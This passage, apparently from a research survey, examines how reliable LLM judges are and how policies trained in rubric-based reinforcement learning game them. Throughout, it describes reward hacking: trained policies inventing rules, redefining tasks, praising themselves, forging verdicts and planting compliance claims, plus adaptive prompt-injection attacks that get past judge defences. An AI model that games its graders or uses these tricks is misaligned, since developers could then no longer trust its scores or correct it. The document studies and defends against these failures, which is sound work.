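Flawed tests also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly when the project had introduced that parameter.

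OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these flaws help the candidate. The flaw engineers cited most often, in 9.4% of the tasks, was tests that checked too little and so could pass an incomplete fix.

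Judges also make mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a piece of work by an AI agent met a given criterion, and compared 2,458 verdicts per model with human labels. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge recognises and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators did about as well (94.5% and 90.5%). The model that gave full marks to the Llama policy's invented rules, gpt-oss-120b, scored 88.9% on reports and 77.1% on coding.

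Such errors add up over a whole rubric. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake on a ten-item rubric. Candidates will therefore often have a real mistake to object to, even with a good judge.

In many of the errors that Peng and colleagues examined, judges either gave full credit for partial evidence or added requirements that the rubric didn't contain. GPT-5.4 often added requirements when judging coding records, by treating optional conditions as compulsory. In these cases the judge has invented a rule, and a candidate that lost points to it would be right to object. A different judge might well agree with the objection, since the errors of the top three models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding.

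Sometimes the rubric is flawed. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of their collected criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One example is a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date specified. Judges in ordinary use still have to apply criteria like these, so they probably make more mistakes than they do on the benchmark.

### What models do when challenged

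A judge that considers objections may abandon correct verdicts as well as incorrect ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured both outcomes in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answer multiple-choice questions from five collections, then confronted each model with a conflicting answer from another model. The first answer was right in roughly half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

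Most of the challenges arrived as a follow-up message from the user. In one condition, though, the model saw the question and both answers in a single fresh prompt and had to pick the more accurate one, as a judge would. The table averages the results over the eight models:

| Form of the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
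| Follow-up with the challenger's full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up with half of the reasoning removed | 34% | 52% |
| Formal follow-up with only the other answer | 16% | 32% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 76% | 93% |

The models did have some ability to tell good challenges from bad, since they always gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Seeing both answers at once helped them most. The gap between the two columns was then 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 when the same reasoning came as a follow-up. (GPT-4o mini was an exception, and changed its answer more often in the side-by-side condition.)

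The flat statement gave no reasons, yet it persuaded the models far more often than a full argument did. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. Some models may also have treated it as an instruction to change the answer, because it consisted only of a claim that the answer should be C, while the formal follow-ups included a request to weigh the challenge against the model's earlier analysis.

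These rates have an awkward consequence for a judge that is usually right. Let a be the share of verdicts that are right before any challenge, W the rate at which the judge corrects wrong verdicts and R the rate at which it abandons right ones. If candidates challenge every verdict, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × W − a × R

For a judge that starts at 50% accuracy, as in this experiment, the side-by-side rates raise accuracy by about 12 points. That is half of the 24.6 points that Kim and Khashabi describe as the net gain, because each rate applies to only half the cases. For a judge that starts at 90%, the same rates lower accuracy by about 22 points. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 64%, above which the judge would do better to ignore every challenge.

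In some respects, this calculation is too pessimistic about a real judge. The models disagreed on the questions used, and a judge would probably change its verdict less often on easy ones. The models were also defending their own answers, not their grading of someone else's work, and all date from 2024 or 2025. But a losing candidate has a reason to challenge every adverse verdict, and most of a good judge's verdicts are correct, so hearing objections helps only if there is a way to tell which ones are sound.

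### Objections in competitive debating

Human debaters have long faced this problem because they can argue about the rules of their contests. In American policy debate, an affirmative team defends a plan under a resolution chosen by a debating organisation, and a negative team opposes the plan. The negative team may object that the plan falls outside the resolution. The encyclopedia article *Topicality (policy debate)* describes the standard form of this objection, known as topicality. The negative team offers an interpretation of the resolution, explains why the plan doesn't meet it, defends the interpretation as the better one, and tells the judge why the objection should decide the round.

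The objector therefore has to make the case, but gains a lot by succeeding. According to DebateUS's *Debating Topicality*, most debaters accept that topicality is a "voting issue", so an affirmative team that loses the argument over topicality loses the debate, however good its plan is.

That reward encourages abuse because the negative can raise the objection in a few seconds, the affirmative usually needs longer to answer it, and only the affirmative can lose the round over it. Many teams raise topicality just to use up their opponents' time, with little intention of pursuing it.

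In a related kind of objection, called theory, a debater asks the judge to enforce a rule that no organisation has adopted. Ritter (2015), in *What Does It All Mean, Basil?*, distinguishes theory from topicality, which can rest on a formal rule that debaters must discuss the set topic. In practice the two are hard to separate. Debaters defend both by appeal to "limits" and "ground", meaning roughly how much a reading of the topic includes and how much it leaves each side to argue. Ritter, a lawyer working for the Texas courts, complains that debaters nearly always support these appeals with only a self-serving sentence or two. Judges have become less willing to take topicality seriously, which Ritter blames partly on the lack of objective principles. If that's right, weak objections have helped make judges less receptive to good ones.

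Ritter proposes borrowing the principles courts use to interpret statutes. A debate judge should start from the ordinary meaning of the words and prefer a reading that gives every word some effect. In Ritter's example, the resolution is that a just society should presume consent for organ procurement from the deceased, and the affirmative argues for collecting dead people's pipe organs. The negative objects that "organ" means a body part. Both sides can quote the Oxford English Dictionary, but in a sentence about consent and the deceased, "organ" ordinarily and plainly means a body part.

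People who share principles can still disagree about how to apply them. Ritter also describes a Texas case about whether a driver had to signal when one lane merged into another. The judges agreed that they had to work out what the legislature meant by "lane", but they disagreed on the answer. Still, nobody's reading won just because it suited the person who proposed it.

A paper on American college debate in *ISSA Proceedings 2006*, from a conference on argumentation, argues that participants can dispute the norms of a discussion and still resolve their disagreement. How well this works depends a good deal on what the objector stands to gain.

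At the World Universities Debating Championship, a successful objection gains less, and the grounds for one are narrower. The team proposing the motion defines it first, and may be tempted to choose a definition that is easy to defend. Debaters call such a definition a squirrel, and the tactic closely resembles task redefinition. Under the championship's manual, WUDC (2023), a definition is invalid only if it contradicts the words of the motion or excludes a large number of the cases they would normally cover. A feeling that the definition goes against the spirit of the motion isn't enough.

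Suppose the motion is to let prisoners vote, and the proposing team limits it to prisoners with less than a week left to serve. The opposition can object and then debate the narrow version anyway, or it can supply a proper definition and argue against that. In the second case, the manual advises the opposition to also answer the original definition with an "even if" argument. The judge penalises the proposing team for its definition, but the opposition still has to argue that the policy is bad.

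A weak objection can count against a team. If the opposition claims that the plan would give imprisoned children the vote, when nobody has suggested this, it gets no credit and the judge may penalise it for a frivolous challenge. A team also cannot create a burden for its opponents just by asserting that they have one. WUDC has revised its manual since then, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia.

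Objections also have to come early. Except in very rare cases, WUDC allows a challenge only in the first opposition speech, or in a brief interjection during the speech that defines the motion. Under the World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), only the first opposition speaker may challenge the original definition, and that speaker must propose a replacement. A team that stays silent has accepted the definition, unless the proposing team significantly alters it later. These deadlines prevent a team from saving an objection until it sees that it is losing. Speakers also lose marks under the World Schools rules if they try to avoid an argument by falsely claiming that the other team gave no reasons. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' debates would have lost marks for this habit.

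### A test for objections

These rules suggest three questions for a judge to ask before acting on an objection.

The judge should be able to check an objection without taking the objector's word for it. An objection usually has two parts, a rule and a claim that someone broke it, and the judge has to check both. Kim and Khashabi's flat statement shows how readily models accept an unsupported claim.

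A correct objection relies on a rule that applies whichever side gains, even if it lowers the objector's own score. A judge can test this by writing down the rule without naming either side and applying it to each response in turn. The objector's motive doesn't matter, since almost everyone who objects to a grade hopes for a better one.

An objection should rest on a requirement that both sides could have known in advance, because candidates can't meet one that appears only after they have finished. DebateUS similarly argues for keeping to common-sense meanings because an affirmative team can't predict every odd definition its opponents might bring.

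In the pyreverse task, a model whose patch works but fails the import could validly object that the tests require a name the task never gave. The Llama policy trained with a pairwise judge made an invalid objection. It added requirements to a user's request for a Python script, which implied that its rival, o3-mini, had ignored the user's instructions.

| Question | The tests demand an unstated name | The rival ignored the required format |
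|---|---|---|
| Can the judge check it without the objector's word? | Yes. The name is in the test file and missing from the task | Only in part. The rival did lack the headings, but only the policy's altered request asked for them |
| Would it hold whichever side gained? | Yes. Any working patch with a different function name deserves the same treatment | No. One requirement was the exact script the policy had just written |
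| Was it open to both sides in advance? | Yes. Every candidate could read the task | No. The requirements first appeared in the policy's response |

Both objections concern a requirement that is missing from the original task, so a judge can settle them by comparing the requirement with an unaltered copy of the request. A judge that does this will uphold the first objection and reject the second. GPT-4.1 checked only whether o3-mini had broken the rule, not whether the rule was in the request.

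Even if the first objection, about the name in the tests, is correct, the patch shouldn't pass automatically. The evaluator should change the name and rerun the tests, which may reveal a real fault in the patch. A policy in training would then gain little from a bogus objection. If an objection could earn full marks by itself, the policy would have reason to try one on every task.

Some correct objections only partly fit the test. A judge can confirm that a criterion is ambiguous by reading it, but can't tell from that which interpretation to enforce. The sensible remedy is to drop the criterion for every candidate, as Peng and colleagues did when building their benchmark.

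Whether an objection can be checked also depends on the judge. A judge can search a task description and confirm in seconds that a function name is missing, but verifying a claim that a maths problem is flawed may take as much work as verifying a solution. The solvers that Kenton and colleagues trained sometimes made that claim, and a judge too weak to solve the problem couldn't have told whether it was true. Rejecting the claim for that reason would be unfair to a solver that had found a real flaw, so the judge would need to pass the claim to a stronger model or a person.

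A judge that ruled correctly on every objection would still miss some errors in the evaluation, because candidates have no reason to report errors that help them. For example, a candidate whose incomplete fix passed SWE-Bench Pro's weaker tests would gain nothing by asking for stricter ones. In a pairwise contest, the rival has a reason to point out such errors, but when a judge scores one response alone, someone else has to look for them.

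## Judge designs and how well they resist

A judge that considers objections also has to resist false ones. Developers can make a judge harder to mislead by changing what it reads, what it does before reading the response, how they train it, or who checks its verdicts.

### Separating the rules from the submission

The simplest defence marks where the submission begins and ends and escapes any forged markers inside it. This identifies the candidate's text, but the judge must still assess whether that text is credible.

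Current chat models seem to offer a stronger separation because their input is divided into messages with different roles. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain the request, and tool messages contain output from programs the model calls, such as a search engine. OpenAI's published rules rank system messages above user messages and give tool messages no authority. A developer could therefore put the candidate's response in a fake tool message, and the model should ignore any instructions in it.

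Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected this to help. They tested it with seven judge models on three tasks: marking maths answers against a reference answer, scoring chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and choosing between two answers. For each judge, task and prompt layout, an attacking model wrote a text, saw how often it worked on 20 questions, and revised it over seven turns. They ran 18 of these searches per combination and tried the best text from each on 60 new questions. The table shows how often the maths judge marked such a text correct, although it contained no solution:

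| Judge | One user message | Instructions in system message | Response in tool message | System message with warning | Tool message with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

The tool message usually made the attacks more successful. Across all three tasks, it clearly raised their success in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly lowered it in one. Many of the successful texts claimed that someone had already checked the answer against the reference. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to treat tool output as fact, which would make such a claim more believable in a tool message. Although a tool message has no authority to give orders, the claim can work without that authority if the judge believes it.

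Warning the judge not to trust the response worked very well for GPT-5.4 on maths. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 1-to-10 task, where attacks succeeded 80% of the time without the warning and 89% with it. Warnings also failed against the policy that invented rules.

One weakness was in the code that read the score, not in the judge model. For the 1-to-10 task, the standard code took the first score in the judge's output, so an attack could win by getting the judge to quote a 10 before it gave a 1. Reading the last score instead adds no overhead, and it often reduced the attacks' success rate a great deal.

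Some defences train the model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ, described in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), puts the two in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Developers who use a closed model through its provider's interface usually can't retrain it this way. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a lighter method that adds a few special tokens to the prompt. Under that paper's definition, an attack succeeds when the model responds to an injected instruction instead of treating it as data. A judge that treats a false compliance claim as data but still believes it would therefore count as having resisted the attack.

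In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including StruQ, against 15 attacks. Splitting the submission into different tokens, which breaks up carefully tuned strings, blocked the most attacks but made the judge substantially worse at ordinary grading. Having another model screen each submission gave a better balance between blocking attacks and grading well, but required one extra model call per response. No defence was best on all three of robustness, accuracy and cost.

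A developer can also delete what the candidate writes about its own work before the judge sees it. For web agents, this made a judge reject more runs that had succeeded. A more selective filter would keep more useful information, but a model has to decide which sentences to cut, and that model reads the same manipulative text as the judge.

### Solving the problem before reading the answer

A judge that can solve the problem itself doesn't have to rely on the candidate's claims. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests blind solving, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the response, and the response passes only if the two final answers match. Praise, invented rules and instructions in the response therefore can't affect the verdict.

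The paper first shows what happens without this protection, in runs where Gemma-3-12B learned from its own verdicts on school maths problems. The judge's instructions already told it to solve each problem independently and to treat any instructions in the answer as untrusted. Five runs differed only in their random seed, and each ended with a check on 256 new problems:

| Seed | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy | Gap between them |
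|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.410 → 0.579 |
| 1 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.414 → 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.410 → 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | 0.410 → 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | 0.410 → 0.399 |

In three of the five runs, the judge accepted many more answers after training, even though no more answers were correct. This didn't happen in the other two runs, so whether it happens is partly luck.

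A repeat of the first three seeds used Qwen3-4B as the judge, solving each problem blind. The judge's pass rate stayed within one problem of the true accuracy in every run, and it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers, all from a single ambiguous problem. The policy did not get measurably better at maths; its accuracy went from 0.242 to 0.211, 0.258 and 0.231 in the three runs.

The low error rate has a simple explanation. A blind judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

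false positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so the rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was far lower because two solvers that are both wrong usually give different answers.

Hiding the response may not be necessary. In related runs with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. It accepted 1.2% when it could still see the response but had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match. The paper concludes that a visible answer biases the judge's working towards it unless the judge has already committed to its own answer.

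That is probably right, but in the Gemma runs the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver had 2,048 and its reasoning mode switched on. Some of the improvement may come from having more room to do the arithmetic. The extra compute is modest, because a blind solution doesn't depend on the response, so one solution could serve a whole group of eight.

Hiding the response from the judge while it writes its own answer should matter more when the response changes the question. GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer before judging the Llama policy's Python script, but it had already read the altered request. A judge that had seen only the user's original request would have solved the right task, though nobody seems to have tested this.

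### When the judge can't solve the problem

The same paper tested solving first on 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose one. The gap here is the rate at which the judge passed the programs it chose, minus the rate at which those programs passed hidden tests.

| Judge | Gap when it only reads the program | Gap when it first writes its own solution |
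|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.225 |

Solving the problem first helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but hurt the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Even the largest judge overrated its choices by more than 22 points. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge couldn't just check whether the candidate's code matched its own and had to go back to assessing the code by reading it.

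When answers can be matched exactly, a weak judge fails differently. If it can solve only 30% of the problems, it will reject roughly 70% of the correct answers. Its false positive rate can also rise to as much as 70%. A wrong answer earns reward only if it repeats one of the judge's mistakes, so a policy could learn those mistakes.

This is a serious limit, since developers most need help when the policy is more accurate than the judge. In the Gemma runs, a judge with 93% accuracy graded a policy with 24% accuracy, because the experiment restricted the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. A developer with a judge that good could have it write an answer key and then grade against the key instead. That wouldn't work for essays and health advice, the main reason for using judges, because they have no final answer to match.

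### Judges trained to reject empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a training run that collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only generic openings of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

They then tried ten empty responses, made up of punctuation marks, a blank space and generic openings in four languages, on five sets of reasoning questions:

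| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues made the 20,000 extra examples by having GPT-4o-mini write solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling every one as incorrect. The examples included none of the ten test inputs. The retrained judge stayed accurate, scoring 94.5% on a standard test of judges and 84.4% on a harder one, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% without the extra examples.

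Ordinary grading practice accounted for most of the gain, lowering the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The empty answers removed most of the remainder and mattered more for the worst case. But all ten test inputs use the same kind of trick, which is similar to the one in the training data. A compliance claim, by contrast, has content and often comes at the end of a response. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future research to study cues at the end of a solution, such as signs that the model has checked its work.

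They also found a simpler fix for maths, which was to remove the question from the prompt so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Results on general reasoning were mixed. The rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of questions but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another, and a judge often needs the question for such tasks anyway. Perhaps a judge that sees the question continues from the empty opening, solves the problem itself, and then finds that its own solution matches the reference. This is consistent with another result, in which Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87.6% of the empty answers to the grade-school problems, instead of 12.8%, when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts. A blind solver avoids this error because it has to match its answer to the one in the response,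 and an empty response has none.

### Attacking the rubric before training starts

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric has gaps. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for these gaps in advance. In their simplest example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. It gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital's name.

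RubricArmor has one model write a complete answer that is meant to meet every criterion while failing the task. The judge grades it. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the alleged defect is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the rubric, and the system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

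The repaired rubrics ranked the better of two responses higher 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of actually writing the bad answer. The rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

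Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. It requires several rounds of model calls for every question, but these are made only once, before training.

The attacker's instructions, however, require it to submit an answer rather than instructions to the grader. The repaired rubrics have therefore been tested against incomplete and mistaken answers, but not against text aimed openly at the judge. A new criterion may not help much against a compliance claim, because a judge that accepts a false claim about the old criteria may also accept one about the new criterion.

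### Panels, and telling a bad judge from a bad rubric

Before fixing anything, a developer needs to know whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two with its panel of three frontier models from different companies. The panel never supplies the reward. It regrades the policy's responses every 25 steps, and a credit counts as wrong only if all three reject it:

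exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject ÷ weight of all new credits

The rate is the share of newly earned points that the panel rejects. If the policy newly earns credit on criteria worth 40 points and the panel rejects 26 of those points, the rate is 65%. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% near the start to 65%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. It stayed far lower with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

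The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but they were of much the same kinds. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the response contained it, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. The second kind of error looks easiest to exploit with a compliance claim, since the judge then reads that the missing part is there.

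The rubrics were also at fault, and a better judge would only have applied them more faithfully. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

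Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. The paper's cheaper signal uses only the policy. It writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, whereas the weak judge's own score was still rising at the end. The gap shows when to stop but not what went wrong. It is also reliable only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, as they did in these runs. If a policy responded to the rubric with empty claims,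 the gap could close while quality collapsed. Each of the four main runs used a single seed, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary.

Using a panel's verdict as the reward works much less well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* required three judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to agree before accepting an answer. After a policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the three separately accepted 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of its wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). They all accepted 55%, almost as many as the strictest judge accepted alone. Training against the panel's joint verdict pushed the policy towards errors that all the judges share. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

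### Planting a weakness to see when it gets found

In a real training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they do know. They add a weakness to the judge on purpose:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, a rigid format and explicit self-praise. Because b is kept separate from the ordinary score, the researchers can see the reward rise while the ordinary score stalls or falls.

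Qwen3-4B was trained on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, with one feature at a time. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The policy found the favoured words by steps 116 and 91 on the two task sets, and the blessings by step 68 on health questions. It did not exploit self-praise until steps 478 and 460. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones, so learning the real task probably discouraged it at first.

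The self-praise weakness did the most damage once found. On health questions, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained with no planted weakness. But in the instruction-following run, Arena-Hard's judge rated the self-praising policy slightly above the one trained without the bonus (10.5 against 8.5), so a developer relying on that benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

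Wang and colleagues then gave a detection agent the training logs, which included the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but not the hidden bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began. For the two self-praise runs, it estimated that the shortcut began at steps 482 and 454, each within six steps of the true start. Over the six hacked runs, it was off by 20 steps on average, compared with about 45 for Claude Code with Sonnet, a general coding agent. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six runs entirely, including one of the self-praise runs.

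The advantage arises because a drift in style is much easier to see by comparison. But the agent needs late responses to compare, so it can more easily date the start of hacking afterwards than detect it at the time. All six runs in the experiment contained hacking, so the results don't measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues also planted only one weakness at a time, while a real judge may have many.

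### Why passing a fixed test isn't enough

Most of these defences have passed tests on manipulations chosen beforehand. Such tests measure how often the judge fails on those inputs, but a policy in training searches among everything it can write for inputs that make the judge fail.

Training can find tricks that an ordinary test of the judge could easily miss. Yang and colleagues' training runs used eight responses to each of 128 questions, or 1,024 responses per step. If a policy writes some unlisted trick once in 10,000 responses, the trick turns up about once every ten steps. Each time the judge rewards it, training makes it more common. A test on 10,000 ordinary responses would contain the trick about once, which would barely change the average score.

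Attacks that adapt to the judge can succeed where standard ones fail. Li and colleagues' standard attacks had little effect on a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform, but optimized text combined with long suffixes got past its defences and inflated the scores. Gros and Gleave's attacks also adapted to the judge, but each used one fixed text for every question. In pairwise comparisons with o3-mini's answers, those texts won at most 13% of the time with six of the seven judges. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained, which wrote a new manipulation for each request, scored 86.2% against o3-mini's answers on the same benchmark. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a judge that resists the fixed texts hasn't been tested against anything like that policy.

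A convincing test would train a fresh policy against the defended judge several times, on tasks where the truth is known from another source. The runs would need to be long, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to emerge in CHERRL and the invented rules took at least 700. The test would also need to confirm that the policy is learning, because a defence can look robust just by slowing training. *Rubric Dropout* checks this by tracking the policy's score on the full rubric for its training questions.

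Blind solving comes closest to passing, but its six runs against a live policy (three with Gemma and three with Qwen3-4B) were short, at most 192 steps each. Two of the five undefended Gemma runs also showed no hacking, and at that rate three runs would all be clean by chance about 6% of the time (0.4³). The Qwen3-4B runs are stronger evidence because all three undefended runs with that policy ended in hacking. The ceiling on false positives is stronger evidence still, but it holds only if the judge can solve the problem and its mistakes are independent of the policy's.

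The table shows how well each defence, including those from earlier experiments, resists the six moves. "Tested" means that someone tried the defence against that move or a very similar one, and "inferred" means that the result follows from how the defence works.

| Move | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance claim | Requiring quoted evidence removed most of the false credit. Putting the response in a tool message often made the claim more effective | Blind solving should make the claim irrelevant where final answers can match |
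| Invented rule | Warnings in the prompt failed | Looking up the rule in the developer's real policy should expose it |
| Task redefinition | Writing its own answer first didn't protect GPT-4.1, which had already read the altered request | Solving from an untouched copy of the request should protect a judge |
| Speaking for the judge | Markers failed when the response forged them. The habit disappeared when a critic joined the training | Escaping should stop forged markers, but not a fake verdict in ordinary prose |
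| Accusing an opponent of misconduct | A right of reply seemed to bring a weak judge back to the mathematics | A program that checks quotations should catch invented ones |
| Instruction to the judge | A warning cut attacks on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2% in maths, but the same kind of warning failed with other judges and tasks | Blind solving should make the instruction irrelevant, because the judge never reads it |
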